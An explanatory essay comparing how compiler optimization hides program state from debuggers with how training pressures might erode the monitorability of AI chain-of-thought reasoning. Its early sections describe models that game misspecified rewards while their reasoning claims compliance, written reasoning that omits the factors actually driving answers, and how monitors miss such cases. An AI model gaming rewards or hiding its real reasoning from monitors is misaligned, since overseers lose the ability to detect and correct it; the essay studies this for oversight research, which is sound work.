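# Will optimization erode the inspectability of AI reasoning as it did for compiled code?

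## What does it mean to inspect a running program or an AI model's reasoning?

Inspectability is how much an outside observer can learn about what a system is computing and why, while it runs or afterwards. Programmers rely on it to find out where ordinary software failed. It has also become a safety matter for artificial intelligence. The most capable AI models now work through hard problems in written text before they answer, and developers read that text, or use other models to check it, for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage.

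Software and AI models are both under constant pressure to run faster and cost less. By the early 1980s, researchers knew that a program optimized for speed no longer matches its source code step by step, so a tool for inspecting it can show the wrong thing. AI reasoning may also become harder to inspect, since text is slow and expensive to produce and a model might learn to reason without it.

### Programs, compilers and debuggers

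A programmer writes source code, a text of named variables and statements that a person can follow. A compiler translates it into machine code, a long list of elementary instructions that tell the processor to fetch a value, add two numbers or jump to another place in the list. The programming language fixes what the program must compute, but the compiler chooses the instructions and where to store each value. Compiler optimization uses that freedom to make the program faster or smaller while producing the same results.

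Programmers carry a simpler picture in their heads, which Polle Zellweger's dissertation at the Xerox PARC laboratory spells out in the chapter *Debuggers for Algol-like Languages*. They imagine a processor that works through the source statements one at a time. Its state at any moment consists of the program text T, the values of the variables V, a program counter PC that marks the statement about to execute, and the chain of procedure calls C that led there. Executing the statement at PC turns one state into the next:

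T(PCᵢ)[{T, Vᵢ, PCᵢ, Cᵢ}] = {T, Vᵢ₊₁, PCᵢ₊₁, Cᵢ₊₁}

A run of the program is a sequence of such states. Working out the sequence by hand is tedious for a small program and nearly impossible for a large one, so programmers use debuggers, which pause a running program and show its position and variables in terms of the source code. When the user sets a breakpoint on a statement, the debugger finds the machine instruction where that statement begins and usually replaces it with one that halts the program. When the user asks for the value of x, the debugger finds where the compiler stored x and prints the contents. Both look-ups rely on debug information, tables in which the compiler records how machine code relates to source lines and variables.

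Programmers inspect a running program to check their beliefs about it, for example that y is never negative at a certain line. The final output seldom shows whether such a belief is true, because an error often appears long after the run first went wrong. Programmers have long expected to be able to stop a program and look inside. The FLIT debugger at MIT introduced user-controlled breakpoints and symbolic variable names in 1959.

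The expectation holds as long as the machine code follows the source statement by statement. Zellweger's example of how it fails is only a few lines long. On the left is the source, on the right what an optimizing compiler makes of it:

```
x := 0                    x := 1
for i in 1..3:            for i in 1..3:
    read a[i]                 read a[i]
    x := 1
```

Setting x to 1 three times is redundant, so the compiler moves that assignment in front of the loop. The earlier assignment of 0 then has no effect, and the compiler deletes it. The program's results stay the same, but if the user pauses at the first "read", a conventional debugger reports that x is 1, while the source code implies it should be 0. A variable in this state is called noncurrent.

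Zellweger would accept two kinds of answer here. A debugger with "expected" behaviour reports that x is 0, as it would without optimization. One with "truthful" behaviour may report that the value is unknown, or that x is now 1 because the compiler moved an assignment. A debugger that does neither gives a wrong value without warning, which is worse than giving no value.

Some compilers avoid the problem by inserting a call to the debugger before every statement. This allows simple and powerful debuggers, but it makes programs very slow, even when nobody is debugging. Keeping the debugging information in tables outside the running code avoids that slowdown. So how much a readable view slows a program depends heavily on where the information is kept.

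### Models that reason in text

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one forward pass, the network processes all the tokens so far, layer by layer, and produces the next token. The system appends that token and runs the network again. The numbers inside the network, called activations, have no obvious translation into any human language. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls this the "black box" problem, in which people can see a model's output but often cannot understand the process that produced it.

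Reasoning models reduce the problem because they write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before answering. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the CoT to a scratchpad. A single pass through the model can do only a limited amount of computation, so the model writes down an intermediate result and takes it back in as input for the next step.

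Developers train models to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored highly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) describes a typical procedure. For a query q, the model writes a chain of thought c and then an output o. The reward r(q, o) depends only on the query and the output. The trainer collects a group of attempts at the same query, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and adjusts the network to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely, including those in the reasoning. Because the reward doesn't depend on c, a chain of thought in clear English gets the same reward as a garbled one that leads to the same answer.

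A monitor is a person or a second model that examines a model's reasoning, actions or activations for signs of misbehaviour. If the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or investigate further.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought can serve an overseer well in one respect and badly in another, and researchers have separate words for this.

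Legibility is whether a human or a monitor can understand the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow, without penalizing mistaken reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives an example of illegible reasoning: when OpenAI published a report on misaligned activity by some of its AI agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from their reasoning, presumably because readers could not have understood the originals.

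Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced activations inside a Claude model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found matching intermediate steps inside the network. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no trace of one, though both explanations read well. Such checks are laborious, and Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because that would require a full reading of the internal computation.

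Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. Yan and Hewitt trained models on a task with a stated word limit while secretly rewarding answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write answers up to three times the limit, but their chains of thought still discussed how to stay within it. Across this and two other tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the attempts that exploited the faulty reward.

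Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model look for security flaws in code. In one case, it wrote that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory. The argument is clear but wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The monitor, a jury of three language models, unanimously accepted the argument despite having the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Over 59 test cases, the jury's verdicts matched the human ones 42% of the time; always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that a reader with only the text can identify the steps that mattered reasonably well in wrong answers, but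 hardly at all in right ones.

### Why written reasoning offers a view, and why the view is fragile

The reference point for this debate is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning might work.

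One reason to inspect a model's written reasoning is that long computations depend on it. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information within a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token that the model writes. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's memory for intermediate results. Severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, so the plan should leave traces in the text.

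The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even where they could manage without it. Phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" turn up in the reasoning of models that are about to do so. Korbak and colleagues admit that they cannot tell how much of the observed success comes from each source. The difference matters because further training could remove a habit, while an architectural limit stays until someone changes the architecture.

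The necessity argument also has a limit. Shah and Farquhar (2026), of Google DeepMind, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the argument shows relevant information must exist in the text, but leaves open whether people can understand that information. So far they mostly can, because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and continue to write in similar ways.

A model may need a chain of thought to reach the right answer and still leave out the factor an overseer cares about. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a medical diagnosis task and kept only cases where the chance of the right answer without written reasoning was below 1%. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Their explanation is that a model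 may need the text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another factor affects the answer within a single forward pass. They expect monitoring to work when the suspicious part itself takes many consecutive passes, which would make it better at detecting an elaborate plot than a subtle bias.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile and describe several ways it could be lost. More reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from English, since the reward depends only on the result. Developers may train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and so weaken its connection to the actual computation. Training answers to look good may also make the reasoning look good, because the same network writes both. New architectures could carry long reasoning in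 the activations, so the model might not need to write any of it down.

Only some of the pressures on this list concern efficiency. A penalty on length saves money, much as a compiler saves instructions, and reasoning in activations could allow more computation without putting each step into words. Training a model's reasoning to avoid offensive content doesn't make it more efficient. If readability declines, one has to identify which of these pressures caused it before blaming optimization for speed or cost.

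In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak attributes the present situation to luck, because ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to be black boxes throughout. Compiled code starts from source code, which is readable because a person wrote it and which still exists after compilation. A chain of thought has no such original, so if the model stops writing down its steps, there is no earlier human text to compare with the activations.

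### The argument under test

The worry that ties compilers to AI models comes down to a short argument:

1. Readable intermediate steps cost resources.
2. Optimization removes what does not pay for itself.
3. Oversight needs those intermediate steps.
4. Therefore efficiency destroys oversight.

Premise 1 is clearly true of written reasoning, where every token requires a forward pass. Davies and Bearman see a competitive incentive to remove the natural-language bottleneck, because doing so could make models significantly more efficient and capable. The premise is only half true of compiled code, since a debugging table in a separate file does not slow the program down.

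The argument depends heavily on what "pay" means in premise 2. Written reasoning helps on hard problems because a standard transformer cannot reach the answer without it, so a process that rewards right answers will keep it. Whether it helps for that reasoning to be in plain English is a separate question. A developer can also make readability part of the goal, so that optimization favors preserving it.

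Premise 3 is open to doubt because overseers have other evidence, especially the model's actions. Davies and Bearman describe CoT monitoring as depending on five conditions: the reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, it must be in readable language, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must improve on watching actions alone. If action monitoring becomes so good that the last condition fails, losing the text would matter little.

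Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody can restore the missing steps afterwards or keep them by giving up some efficiency. It therefore helps to separate three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that optimization hides some of what an inspector could otherwise see. The short loop example with x proves this for compilers. For AI, the evidence has to show that readability or monitorability fell because developers pursued speed, lower cost or better performance. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI itself reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but a drop in one model is not enough to establish its cause.

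A stronger claim is that someone who knows the optimization can predict what will be lost. A compiler moves and deletes assignments by explicit rules, so one can work out when x will be wrong. Reinforcement learning has no such rules for how the reasoning text will change. The warnings in the 2025 position paper are at least dated forecasts that can be tested against later models.

The strongest claim is that no one can restore the lost inspectability without giving up too much in return. For AI, the monitorability tax is the performance or money given up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Zellweger's standard for software was that an optimized program that supports debugging should be no larger and no slower than the unoptimized version, since otherwise one might as well not optimize. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Korbak and colleagues left open how much monitorability is enough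 for safety in a given domain, and without an answer it is hard to say what tax would be too high.

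## How does compiler optimization hide what a program is doing?

In the loop example above, the optimized program held a value for x, but it was the wrong one for that point in the source. An optimized program can also hold no value at all for a variable that appears in the source, yet still produce the right result.

### A function whose variables disappear

The code below on the left is a small C function. The code on the right is one version that an optimizing compiler may produce, translated back into C to make it readable.

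```
int f(int a) {              int f(int a) {
    int x = a * 2;
    int y = x + 1;
    g(a);                       g(a);
    return y;                   return 2 * a + 1;
}                           }
```

Suppose the program calls f with a = 5, and the programmer pauses execution inside g. In unoptimized code, each variable has its own place in memory, so the programmer can look back from g to its caller f and read a = 5, x = 10 and y = 11.

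The optimizing compiler has to preserve only what f does for the rest of the program, which is to call g with 5 and return 11. The variable x is used only to compute y, so the compiler can eliminate it by rewriting y as 2a + 1. The compiler can also put this arithmetic before or after the call to g, because f doesn't use y until g returns, and g receives a copy of a and cannot change f's own. If the arithmetic comes first, the program must keep 11 while g runs. If it comes afterward, the program keeps only a, which is 5, and 10 and 11 are stored nowhere during the call.

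A debugger could still calculate both numbers if the compiler had recorded that x is 2a and y is 2a + 1, and if the value of a were still available. If the last line of f were "return 0", the program would need none of f's variables after the call, so the compiler would have no reason to keep a either. Once g had overwritten its own copy of a, the debugger could not recover x.

Tice and Graham (2000), in *A Practical Approach for Recovery of Evicted Variables*, trace the difficulty of inspecting variables in optimized code to a difference between a variable's scope and its lifetime. If a function f uses x only to compute y, the scope of x still runs to the closing brace of f, so the programmer may reasonably ask for its value anywhere in the function. Its lifetime, the stretch in which the computation still needs its value, ends as soon as the program has y. Optimization removes values that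 no later result depends on, even if a programmer wants to look at them.

### Why programmers do not simply switch it off

Turning optimization off would avoid all this, but programs would run more slowly. Copperman (1993), in *Debugging Optimized Code Without Being Misled*, describes scientific programs that run for hours when the compiler automatically parallelizes them, spreading the work over many processors, but would otherwise run for days. Ordinary optimizations usually gain less, but some programs cannot do without them, such as software for small embedded devices or for systems that must respond by a deadline.

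The design of processors explains part of the gain. Adl-Tabatabai (1992), in *Nonresident and Endangered Variables*, worked with the iWarp processor, which could do a floating-point multiplication, a floating-point addition, two integer operations or memory accesses, and a loop-end test in a single cycle. To use this capacity, the compiler has to find independent instructions and schedule them in the same cycle, even when they come from different source statements. Code that finished each statement before starting the next would leave much of the processor idle.

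Programmers can also compile a second, unoptimized version for debugging. This often works, but Copperman shows that a bug may appear in only one of the two versions. In one of his examples, a program reserves ten bytes for an array b, followed directly by a one-byte variable c. A loop meant to clear the array runs once too often and overwrites c as well. An optimizing compiler may start each variable at a multiple of four bytes because the processor fetches such data faster. This leaves two unused bytes after b, where the extra write does no harm. The compiler is correct in both cases, because optimizations preserve the behaviour of correct programs but not necessarily of programs with bugs.

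### Missing, misplaced and outdated values

Adl-Tabatabai distinguishes two problems for debuggers. The data-value problem is finding what a variable should contain when the program is paused. The code-location problem is finding which source statement the program has reached, or where to stop it when the programmer asks to stop at a particular statement.

Dead-store elimination causes data-value problems by deleting assignments whose values the program never reads later. Suppose a program assigns a new value to `a`, passes `a` to a function and never uses `a` again. The compiler can pass the new value directly and skip the assignment. In Copperman's version of this example, the programmer pauses at the call and checks `a` to see what the function will receive, but the debugger shows the old value.

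Compilers also delete code that can never run, which may include the programmer's diagnostic code. Zellweger's chapter *Optimization and the Problems It Causes for Debugging* describes a program that prints diagnostic messages only if a variable called debug is true. The program sets debug to false at the start. The compiler determines that debug is always false and removes every statement that depends on it. Setting debug to true from the debugger then has no effect, because the machine code for printing the messages no longer exists.

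Register reuse hides values that the program has computed. Registers are a small set of very fast storage cells inside the processor, and the compiler assigns the same register to several variables whose lifetimes do not overlap. Storing a new variable overwrites the old one's value, which may then exist nowhere. The same can happen in memory. Zellweger describes two consecutive loops whose counters, i and j, share a location. If the user asks for i during the second loop, a naive debugger shows the value of j.

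Sometimes the correct value exists but the debugger reads the wrong location. If the compiler keeps a variable in a register for the length of a loop, the copy in memory goes out of date. A debugger that reads memory then gives the right value on the first pass through the loop and a wrong one on every later pass. Better compiler records of where values are stored can fix this fault completely, but they cannot by themselves recover a value that the program has overwritten.

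Code motion moves a computation to an earlier or later point, as with the assignment to x in the earlier loop example. When an assignment moves, the variable can lose its old value earlier than the source implies or keep it longer. Compilers also reorder code on a much smaller scale, interleaving the instructions of neighbouring statements to keep a processor such as iWarp busy.

### Ambiguous and missing positions

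Code motion can also make a debugger report an error at the wrong statement. Suppose a loop contains the statement x := Fun[c], which gives the same result on every iteration, so the compiler moves it in front of the loop, just after c := d + 1. If Fun returns a number too large for x, the program halts there. In Zellweger's account, a conventional debugger reports that the error happened in c := d + 1, and the programmer starts looking for a fault in a statement that is correct.

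Inlining replaces a call to a procedure with a copy of the procedure's code, which saves the work of calling and returning. A procedure with two callers then exists in two places, and if no other calls remain, the compiler drops the original. To stop the program at one line of the procedure, the debugger has to set a breakpoint in each copy. A conventional debugger has no record of the copies, so it may place the breakpoint in an unrelated procedure that comes next.

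An inlined procedure can also disappear from the call chain. Copperman tested this in 1993 with a small program in which main called d, d called c, c called b and b called a. The compiler inlined b. When he paused the program inside a, five combinations of compiler and debugger produced a call chain, but only the gcc compiler with the gdb debugger listed b. Borland's Turbo debugger also left out c, because of a separate optimization of how procedures keep track of their callers.

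Merging identical code, also called cross-jumping, creates the opposite problem, because one piece of machine code then stands for several source statements. In Zellweger's example, a loop counts i from 1 to 6. For even i it stores i in an array, and for odd i it stores 2i. Both branches then mark the entry as filled. The compiler keeps a single copy of the shared instructions and sends both branches through it. A programmer who sets a breakpoint at the end of the odd branch expects to see only odd values of i, but the program stops there on every pass, including the three when i is even. The programmer then has good reason to think that the program took the wrong branch, even though every variable holds the correct value.

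### Current, noncurrent and endangered variables

If a compiler keeps track of its changes, a debugger can in principle determine which variables have reliable values when the program is paused. John Hennessy's *Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code* (1982) was the first journal paper on this problem. Copperman and McDowell (1992) summarize his terms in *A Further Note on Hennessy's "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code"*: a variable is current at a point in the optimized code if it has the same value as at the corresponding point in the unoptimized code, and noncurrent otherwise. According to Adl-Tabatabai, Hennessy calls a variable endangered if it is noncurrent along at least one of the paths by which the program could have reached that point.

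A shortened form of one of Zellweger's examples shows why the path matters:

```
                            j = b + c;
if (cond) {                 if (cond) {
    j = b + c;
    w = j;                      w = j;
} else {                    } else {
    w = b;                      w = b;
    j = 1;
}                           }
z = w + 3;                  z = w + 3;
j = b + c;
x = j - 17;                 x = j - 17;
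```

The source, on the left, computes b + c in two places. The compiler computes it once at the top and deletes j = 1 because nothing reads that value. If b is 2 and c is 3, then j is 5 when the program pauses at z = w + 3, whichever branch it took. That matches the source if cond was true, but if cond was false, j should be 1. So j is endangered at this line, and without information about which branch ran, a debugger can't determine whether 5 is correct.

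Hennessy's method works mainly within a basic block, a straight stretch of code with one entry and one exit. The compiler records the order of assignments in the source and in the machine code. When the program pauses, the debugger looks for variables whose assignments are overdue, which Hennessy called roll-forward variables, and variables whose assignments ran too soon, which he called roll-back variables. Roll-forward variables are easier to recover because the debugger can often carry out the pending assignment itself, whereas an assignment that ran too soon may have destroyed the old value.

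The algorithms contained errors, which David Wall, Amitabh Srivastava and Fred Templin corrected in 1985. Their version first collects the variables whose last assignment in the block has already run, because an earlier, deleted assignment to the same variable no longer matters.

Copperman and McDowell found a different weakness, which came from changes in compilers. Hennessy had assumed that optimized code assigns to each variable at most once per basic block. Take this block, and pause just before the last line:

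```
F = D;
G = F + A;
F = E;
```

In 1982, a compiler would typically keep the first value of the variable F in a temporary register and write only the last value to F's memory location. A debugger that looked in memory would find the wrong value, so Hennessy's algorithm correctly reported F as noncurrent. By 1992, processors had more registers, and debuggers could temporarily treat that register as F's location. This made F current, but even the corrected algorithm still reported it as noncurrent.

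The obvious repair, counting every assignment that survives, leads to the opposite error. If the programmer adds a line F = H just before F = E, the compiler deletes it because nothing reads that value. At F = E, the source implies that F equals H, but F still holds the value it got from D, and the repaired algorithm wrongly reports F as current. Copperman and McDowell accept that Hennessy's assumption was valid when he made it. But his predictions held only for compilers that worked as he assumed, and ten years later many no longer did.

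Copperman's method depends less on the particular compiler. At each point where the program pauses, it finds the assignments that could have supplied the variable's value in the source code and those that could have supplied it in the optimized code, then compares the two sets. The method handles inlining, merged code and most code motion, but it doesn't apply to parts of the program where the compiler has made certain other transformations, such as interchanging two nested loops.

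### Expected or truthful answers

When a debugger detects that a variable is noncurrent, it can give the user the expected answer, which hides the optimization, or the truthful one, which reveals it. Zellweger (1983), in *An Interactive High-Level Debugger for Control-Flow Optimized Programs*, called these "transparent" and "correct" behaviour and preferred the first. For inlined and merged code, Zellweger's debugger, Navigator, always achieved correct behaviour and usually achieved transparent behaviour.

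Navigator handles merged code by recording which path the program took to reach it. When the user sets a breakpoint in a merged region, the debugger adds a hidden breakpoint on each path leading into it. These hidden breakpoints record the path and let the program continue. When the program reaches the shared code, Navigator stops it only if it came from the branch the user meant. This adds no overhead to ordinary runs, because the extra work starts only when someone sets such a breakpoint.

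A debugger cannot always show the behaviour a user would expect from the unoptimized program. If the compiler has moved a statement out of a loop, a breakpoint on that statement could refer to its new location or its original place in the loop. The user might want to stop at the new location to see what the statement does, or at the original one to inspect the variables on each pass. Zellweger argues in *Solution Techniques*, another chapter of her dissertation, that only the user can know which is meant, so no debugger can fully imitate an unoptimized program whose statements have moved. A debugger could undo the effects of most optimizations if every change the program made were recorded, but this would be less efficient than not optimizing the program.

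A truthful debugger can withhold a value, show it with a warning, or explain what the compiler did. Each option gives the programmer less information than an unoptimized program would, but an unmarked wrong value does more harm because it can suggest a nonexistent bug or hide a real one. A programmer who knows a value is missing can look for it elsewhere, for example by pausing the program earlier.

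None of the combinations of compiler and debugger that Copperman tried in his survey gave expected or truthful answers throughout. One of his programs read the number 8 into x, printed it and later set x to 5, and he asked each debugger for the value of x after that last assignment. For code compiled with gcc, two widely used debuggers, gdb and dbx, both reported 8, because the compiler had deleted the assignment of 5. Borland's debugger truthfully reported that optimization had eliminated the variable. MetaWare's reported the expected 5, but only because its compiler had turned off dead-store elimination when he asked for debug information, and so produced slower code.

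In a bug-tracker discussion at LLVM, a widely used compiler project, one programmer said he would rather the debugger show a potentially misleading value than none, because he could step through the program and read the machine code to find out what had happened. The objection was that the debugger had no way to mark the value as possibly stale, so it could badly mislead other users. His preference makes sense for an expert who already distrusts what the debugger shows and can check it against other evidence.

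### How often values go missing

Adl-Tabatabai, working with Thomas Gross at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how much of this occurs in real programs. He compiled three programs from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite, and twelve short numerical routines with an optimizing C compiler for iWarp, and he averaged the results for the twelve routines. He treated every machine instruction as a place where the program might stop.

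To count out-of-step values, he called a variable "endangered" if its stored value might not be the expected one, a broader definition than Hennessy's. He then tried a simple recovery method, in which the debugger finds a delayed value in a register or gets it by executing one pending instruction.

| Programs | Stopping points with an endangered variable | Still affected after recovery |
|---|---|---|
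| li (Lisp interpreter) | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| espresso (logic-circuit minimizer) | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| eqntott (truth-table generator) | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Numerical routines (average of 12) | 20.8% | 16.2% |

These figures probably understate the effect of a more aggressive compiler. This one reordered instructions only within basic blocks, which averaged 1.2 to 2.1 source statements, so it had little to rearrange.

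Evicted variables were far more common. Tice and Graham report that Adl-Tabatabai and Gross found at least one at 30–60% of all possible breakpoint locations. The compiler reused some registers and function calls overwrote others, even though registers were not scarce. iWarp had 128 of them, 94 of which the compiler could use, and none of the test programs ran out.

The percentages count locations in the code, not variables, so an affected location may be missing one variable while the rest are readable. The measurements also weight every instruction equally, however often it runs, and do not reflect which variables a programmer would want to see.

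The debugger's method also affects how many values count as lost. Some debuggers of the time treated a variable as gone after its last use, although its value stays in the register until it is overwritten. Adl-Tabatabai's analysis tracked when registers were overwritten and found noticeably more readable values in the same machine code.

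## How does debug information recover the view, and how much does it recover?

When an optimized program pauses, a debugger can read only the processor's registers, the memory and the address of the next instruction. To match these to source lines and variables, it needs notes that the compiler made during optimization. On Linux and most Unix-like systems, compilers write these notes in a standard format called DWARF.

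### How a debugger rebuilds the source view

DWARF describes a program as a tree. Each function, variable and type has an entry with attributes such as its name, and the entries for local variables are below the entry for their function. A separate line table links the addresses of machine instructions to a file, line and column. The debugger uses this table to find the address for a breakpoint and the source line where a program crashed. The table would be huge if it had a row for every instruction, so the compiler stores a short program that regenerates it. *Introduction to the DWARF Debugging Format* (Eager, 2012) gives an example in which this program takes up 31 bytes for a small C function.

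To find a variable, the debugger evaluates a location expression, a sequence of simple operations on a stack of numbers. In unoptimized code, the expression may just be "twelve bytes below the base of the function's stack frame". An optimized variable may move between memory and registers, so the compiler writes a location list, which gives a different expression for each range of instruction addresses. Under Version 5 of the DWARF standard (DWARF Committee, 2017), a variable counts as unavailable at any address the list doesn't cover.

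An expression can also compute a value that the program never stored. In the earlier example, optimization removed the variables x, which equals 2a, and y, which equals 2a + 1, from the function f. Suppose that a is 5 and that the compiler keeps it in register 3 during the call to g. The compiler can then describe the two missing variables like this, with the state of the stack on the right:

```
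x:  DW_OP_breg3 0          push register 3       5
    DW_OP_lit2             push 2                5  2
    DW_OP_mul              multiply              10
    DW_OP_stack_value      this is x itself

y:  DW_OP_breg3 0          push register 3       5
    DW_OP_lit2             push 2                5  2
    DW_OP_mul              multiply              10
    DW_OP_plus_uconst 1    add 1                 11
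    DW_OP_stack_value      this is y itself
```

Without the last operation, the debugger would treat 10 as the memory address of x. With it, the programmer sees x = 10 and y = 11, even though the program has not computed either number yet.

If the program pauses inside g, register 3 may no longer contain a, because g can reuse the register. By convention, g must first save the old contents and restore them before it returns. Another DWARF table, the call frame information, has rules for finding the caller's register values at each instruction address. The debugger applies the rule for register 3, gets 5 from where g saved it, and evaluates the expressions for x and y. The debugger also obtains the chain of calls by repeating this procedure from g to f and from f to its caller, which is called unwinding the stack.

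Unwinding alone misses inlined procedures, because the machine never made those calls. The compiler can add a debug entry that gives the addresses of the copied instructions and the source line of the original call. The debugger can then list the procedure in the call chain and set a breakpoint in each copy.

In the variant of f that ends with "return 0", the program doesn't need a after the call to g, so g may overwrite the only copy. Version 5 also lets the compiler describe a as the value that a certain register held on entry to f, and a record of the call in f's caller can show what value was passed. If the caller wrote f(5), or still holds the argument somewhere, the debugger can recover a, and from it x and y.

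### From 1988 to the draft of Version 6

Brian Russell of Bell Labs developed DWARF in 1988 for Unix System V's C compiler and debugger. DWARF gained support for optimized code in stages.

| Version | Date | Relevant additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1992 | Basic descriptions of C programs, in a bulky encoding |
| 2 | 1993, draft only | Mainly a more compact encoding |
| 3 | December 2005 | Scopes whose code lies in several separate places; a mark for the end of a function's set-up code |
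| 4 | June 2010 | A clearer distinction between expressions for locations and for values; line-table support for optimization based on profiles of earlier runs |
| 5 | February 2017 | Records of calls and their parameters; default entries in location lists; separate files for debug information |
| 6 | Working draft, April 2026 | Expressions that can manipulate locations as well as numbers; call records for functions that the compiler has optimized away |

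The twelve-year gap after Version 2 had organizational causes. According to the foreword of the DWARF Committee's *DWARF Debugging Information Format Version 6* (2026), the trade group behind the format dissolved shortly after it released the Version 2 draft, and the committee reorganized only in 1999. Work on Version 6 began in 2021. The draft of 27 April 2026 still has "To be written" in place of a list of changes, and Version 5 remains the published standard. Six's *Overview of a DWARF-6 change* explains that locations needed a new treatment because the older expressions could not describe how compilers place objects on graphics processors.

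The DWARF standard defines what each record means but not how much a compiler has to record, so a compiler can follow the standard and still leave a great deal out. In the DWARF Committee's example, one compiler records that a variable moves from memory to a register for part of a function, while another records only the memory location. Both produce valid DWARF, but a debugger that relies on the second compiler's record may show an outdated value.

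### Why the record costs almost nothing at run time

Compilers are supposed to generate the same machine code whether or not the programmer asks for debug information. Xu and Sun call this property Compilation Consistency Modulo Debug Information. It matters because companies often ship programs without debug information. If such a program crashes, a programmer can recompile it with the same settings plus debug information, and use that information to interpret the state of the crashed program. If the two versions differ, the debugger can give wrong results, or the bug may disappear from the new version. A violation can also break the program itself, as when GCC once miscompiled the Linux kernel.

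In principle, the rule is simple to test by compiling the same source twice, with and without debug information, and comparing the results. GCC's -fcompare-debug option does this by comparing the compiler's final internal representation of the two versions. Even so, Xu and Sun describe their work as the first to introduce the problem to researchers.

Because of this rule, a program executes the same instructions with or without debug information. The tables also stay out of memory during normal use, and a debugger reads them from the file when needed. In Eager's listing of a compiled file, the machine code has the label LOAD, which marks it for loading into memory, but the debug sections do not.

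The rule also limits what a debugger can recover. Keeping x in a register for a few more instructions for a programmer to read would change the machine code. The compiler may therefore only describe what optimization leaves behind. LLVM's documentation says that debug information will not stop the compiler from inlining procedures or from reordering, merging and cleaning up blocks of code.

### Storage, build time and labour

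The remaining overhead arises before and after the program runs. Eager writes that debugging data is often much larger than the program's own code and data. In his example, a small C function compiles to 123 bytes of machine code, while its debug sections total 681 bytes, about five and a half times as much.

Large C++ programs make this worse, because each separately compiled file may repeat descriptions of the same thousands of declarations. The linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, then has to process every copy. DWARF version 5 lets the compiler keep most debug information in separate files that the linker can ignore, which shortens builds and makes the finished program smaller. Dyninst's *Whats new in DWARF* also lists dwz, a compression tool, and debuginfod, a server from which debuggers can fetch debug information over a network. A company can thus ship a compact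 program and keep the tables on its own machines, as long as it stores the matching tables for every release.

Whenever an optimization moves, copies or deletes code, it must also update the debug information, and compiler developers often have to write these updates by hand. Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Debug Information Updates in LLVM via Control-Flow Conformance Analysis* that this work is complex and prone to errors, which leave the information wrong or missing. Their method calculates which line information an optimization should have produced and compares it with what the optimization actually produced. They found discrepancies in many of LLVM's optimizations.

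### How complete and correct the record is

Debug information can have gaps even for a very small program. In *Testing debug info of optimised programs*, Stinnett and Kell compiled an eight-line function that adds up numbers in a loop, using Clang 13, LLVM's C compiler, at the low optimization level O1. Of the 17 machine instructions, 6 had the wrong source line. The running total was unavailable at 4 of them.

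Researchers have built several tools to find such defects automatically, and each needs a standard of comparison. Li, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Debug Information Validation for Optimized Code*, generated many variants of a program, each of which in effect printed certain variables at certain lines, and then automatically checked the values a debugger displayed. This led to 47 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, 11 of which developers had fixed by publication, and to 2 confirmed bugs in the Rust compiler after three days of testing. The method is good at finding wrong values but poor at finding missing ones, because printing a variable forces the compiler to keep a value it might otherwise have discarded.

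Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?*, avoided this problem by leaving the programs unchanged. They stepped through optimized and unoptimized versions of random programs and looked for implausible differences in lines, call chains, variable scopes and function arguments. One check flags a line if its call chain includes a function that never appears there in the unoptimized run. This finds real bugs, but Stinnett and Kell (2026), in *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees*, object that an empty call chain or the correct chain in reverse order would pass the check.

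Missing values are harder to judge, because the unoptimized program shows what x should be but not whether an optimizing compiler could have kept x readable. Assaiante and Di Luna (2022), in *Where Did My Variable Go?*, conclude that no reference exists for separating unavoidable losses from compiler defects, so they test conjectures instead. They expect a local variable to be readable when the program passes it to an external function, and a global variable to be readable when the program writes to it. They also expect a local variable's availability only to decrease over the course of a function. If a variable vanishes and then returns, the compiler has probably made a mistake in between.

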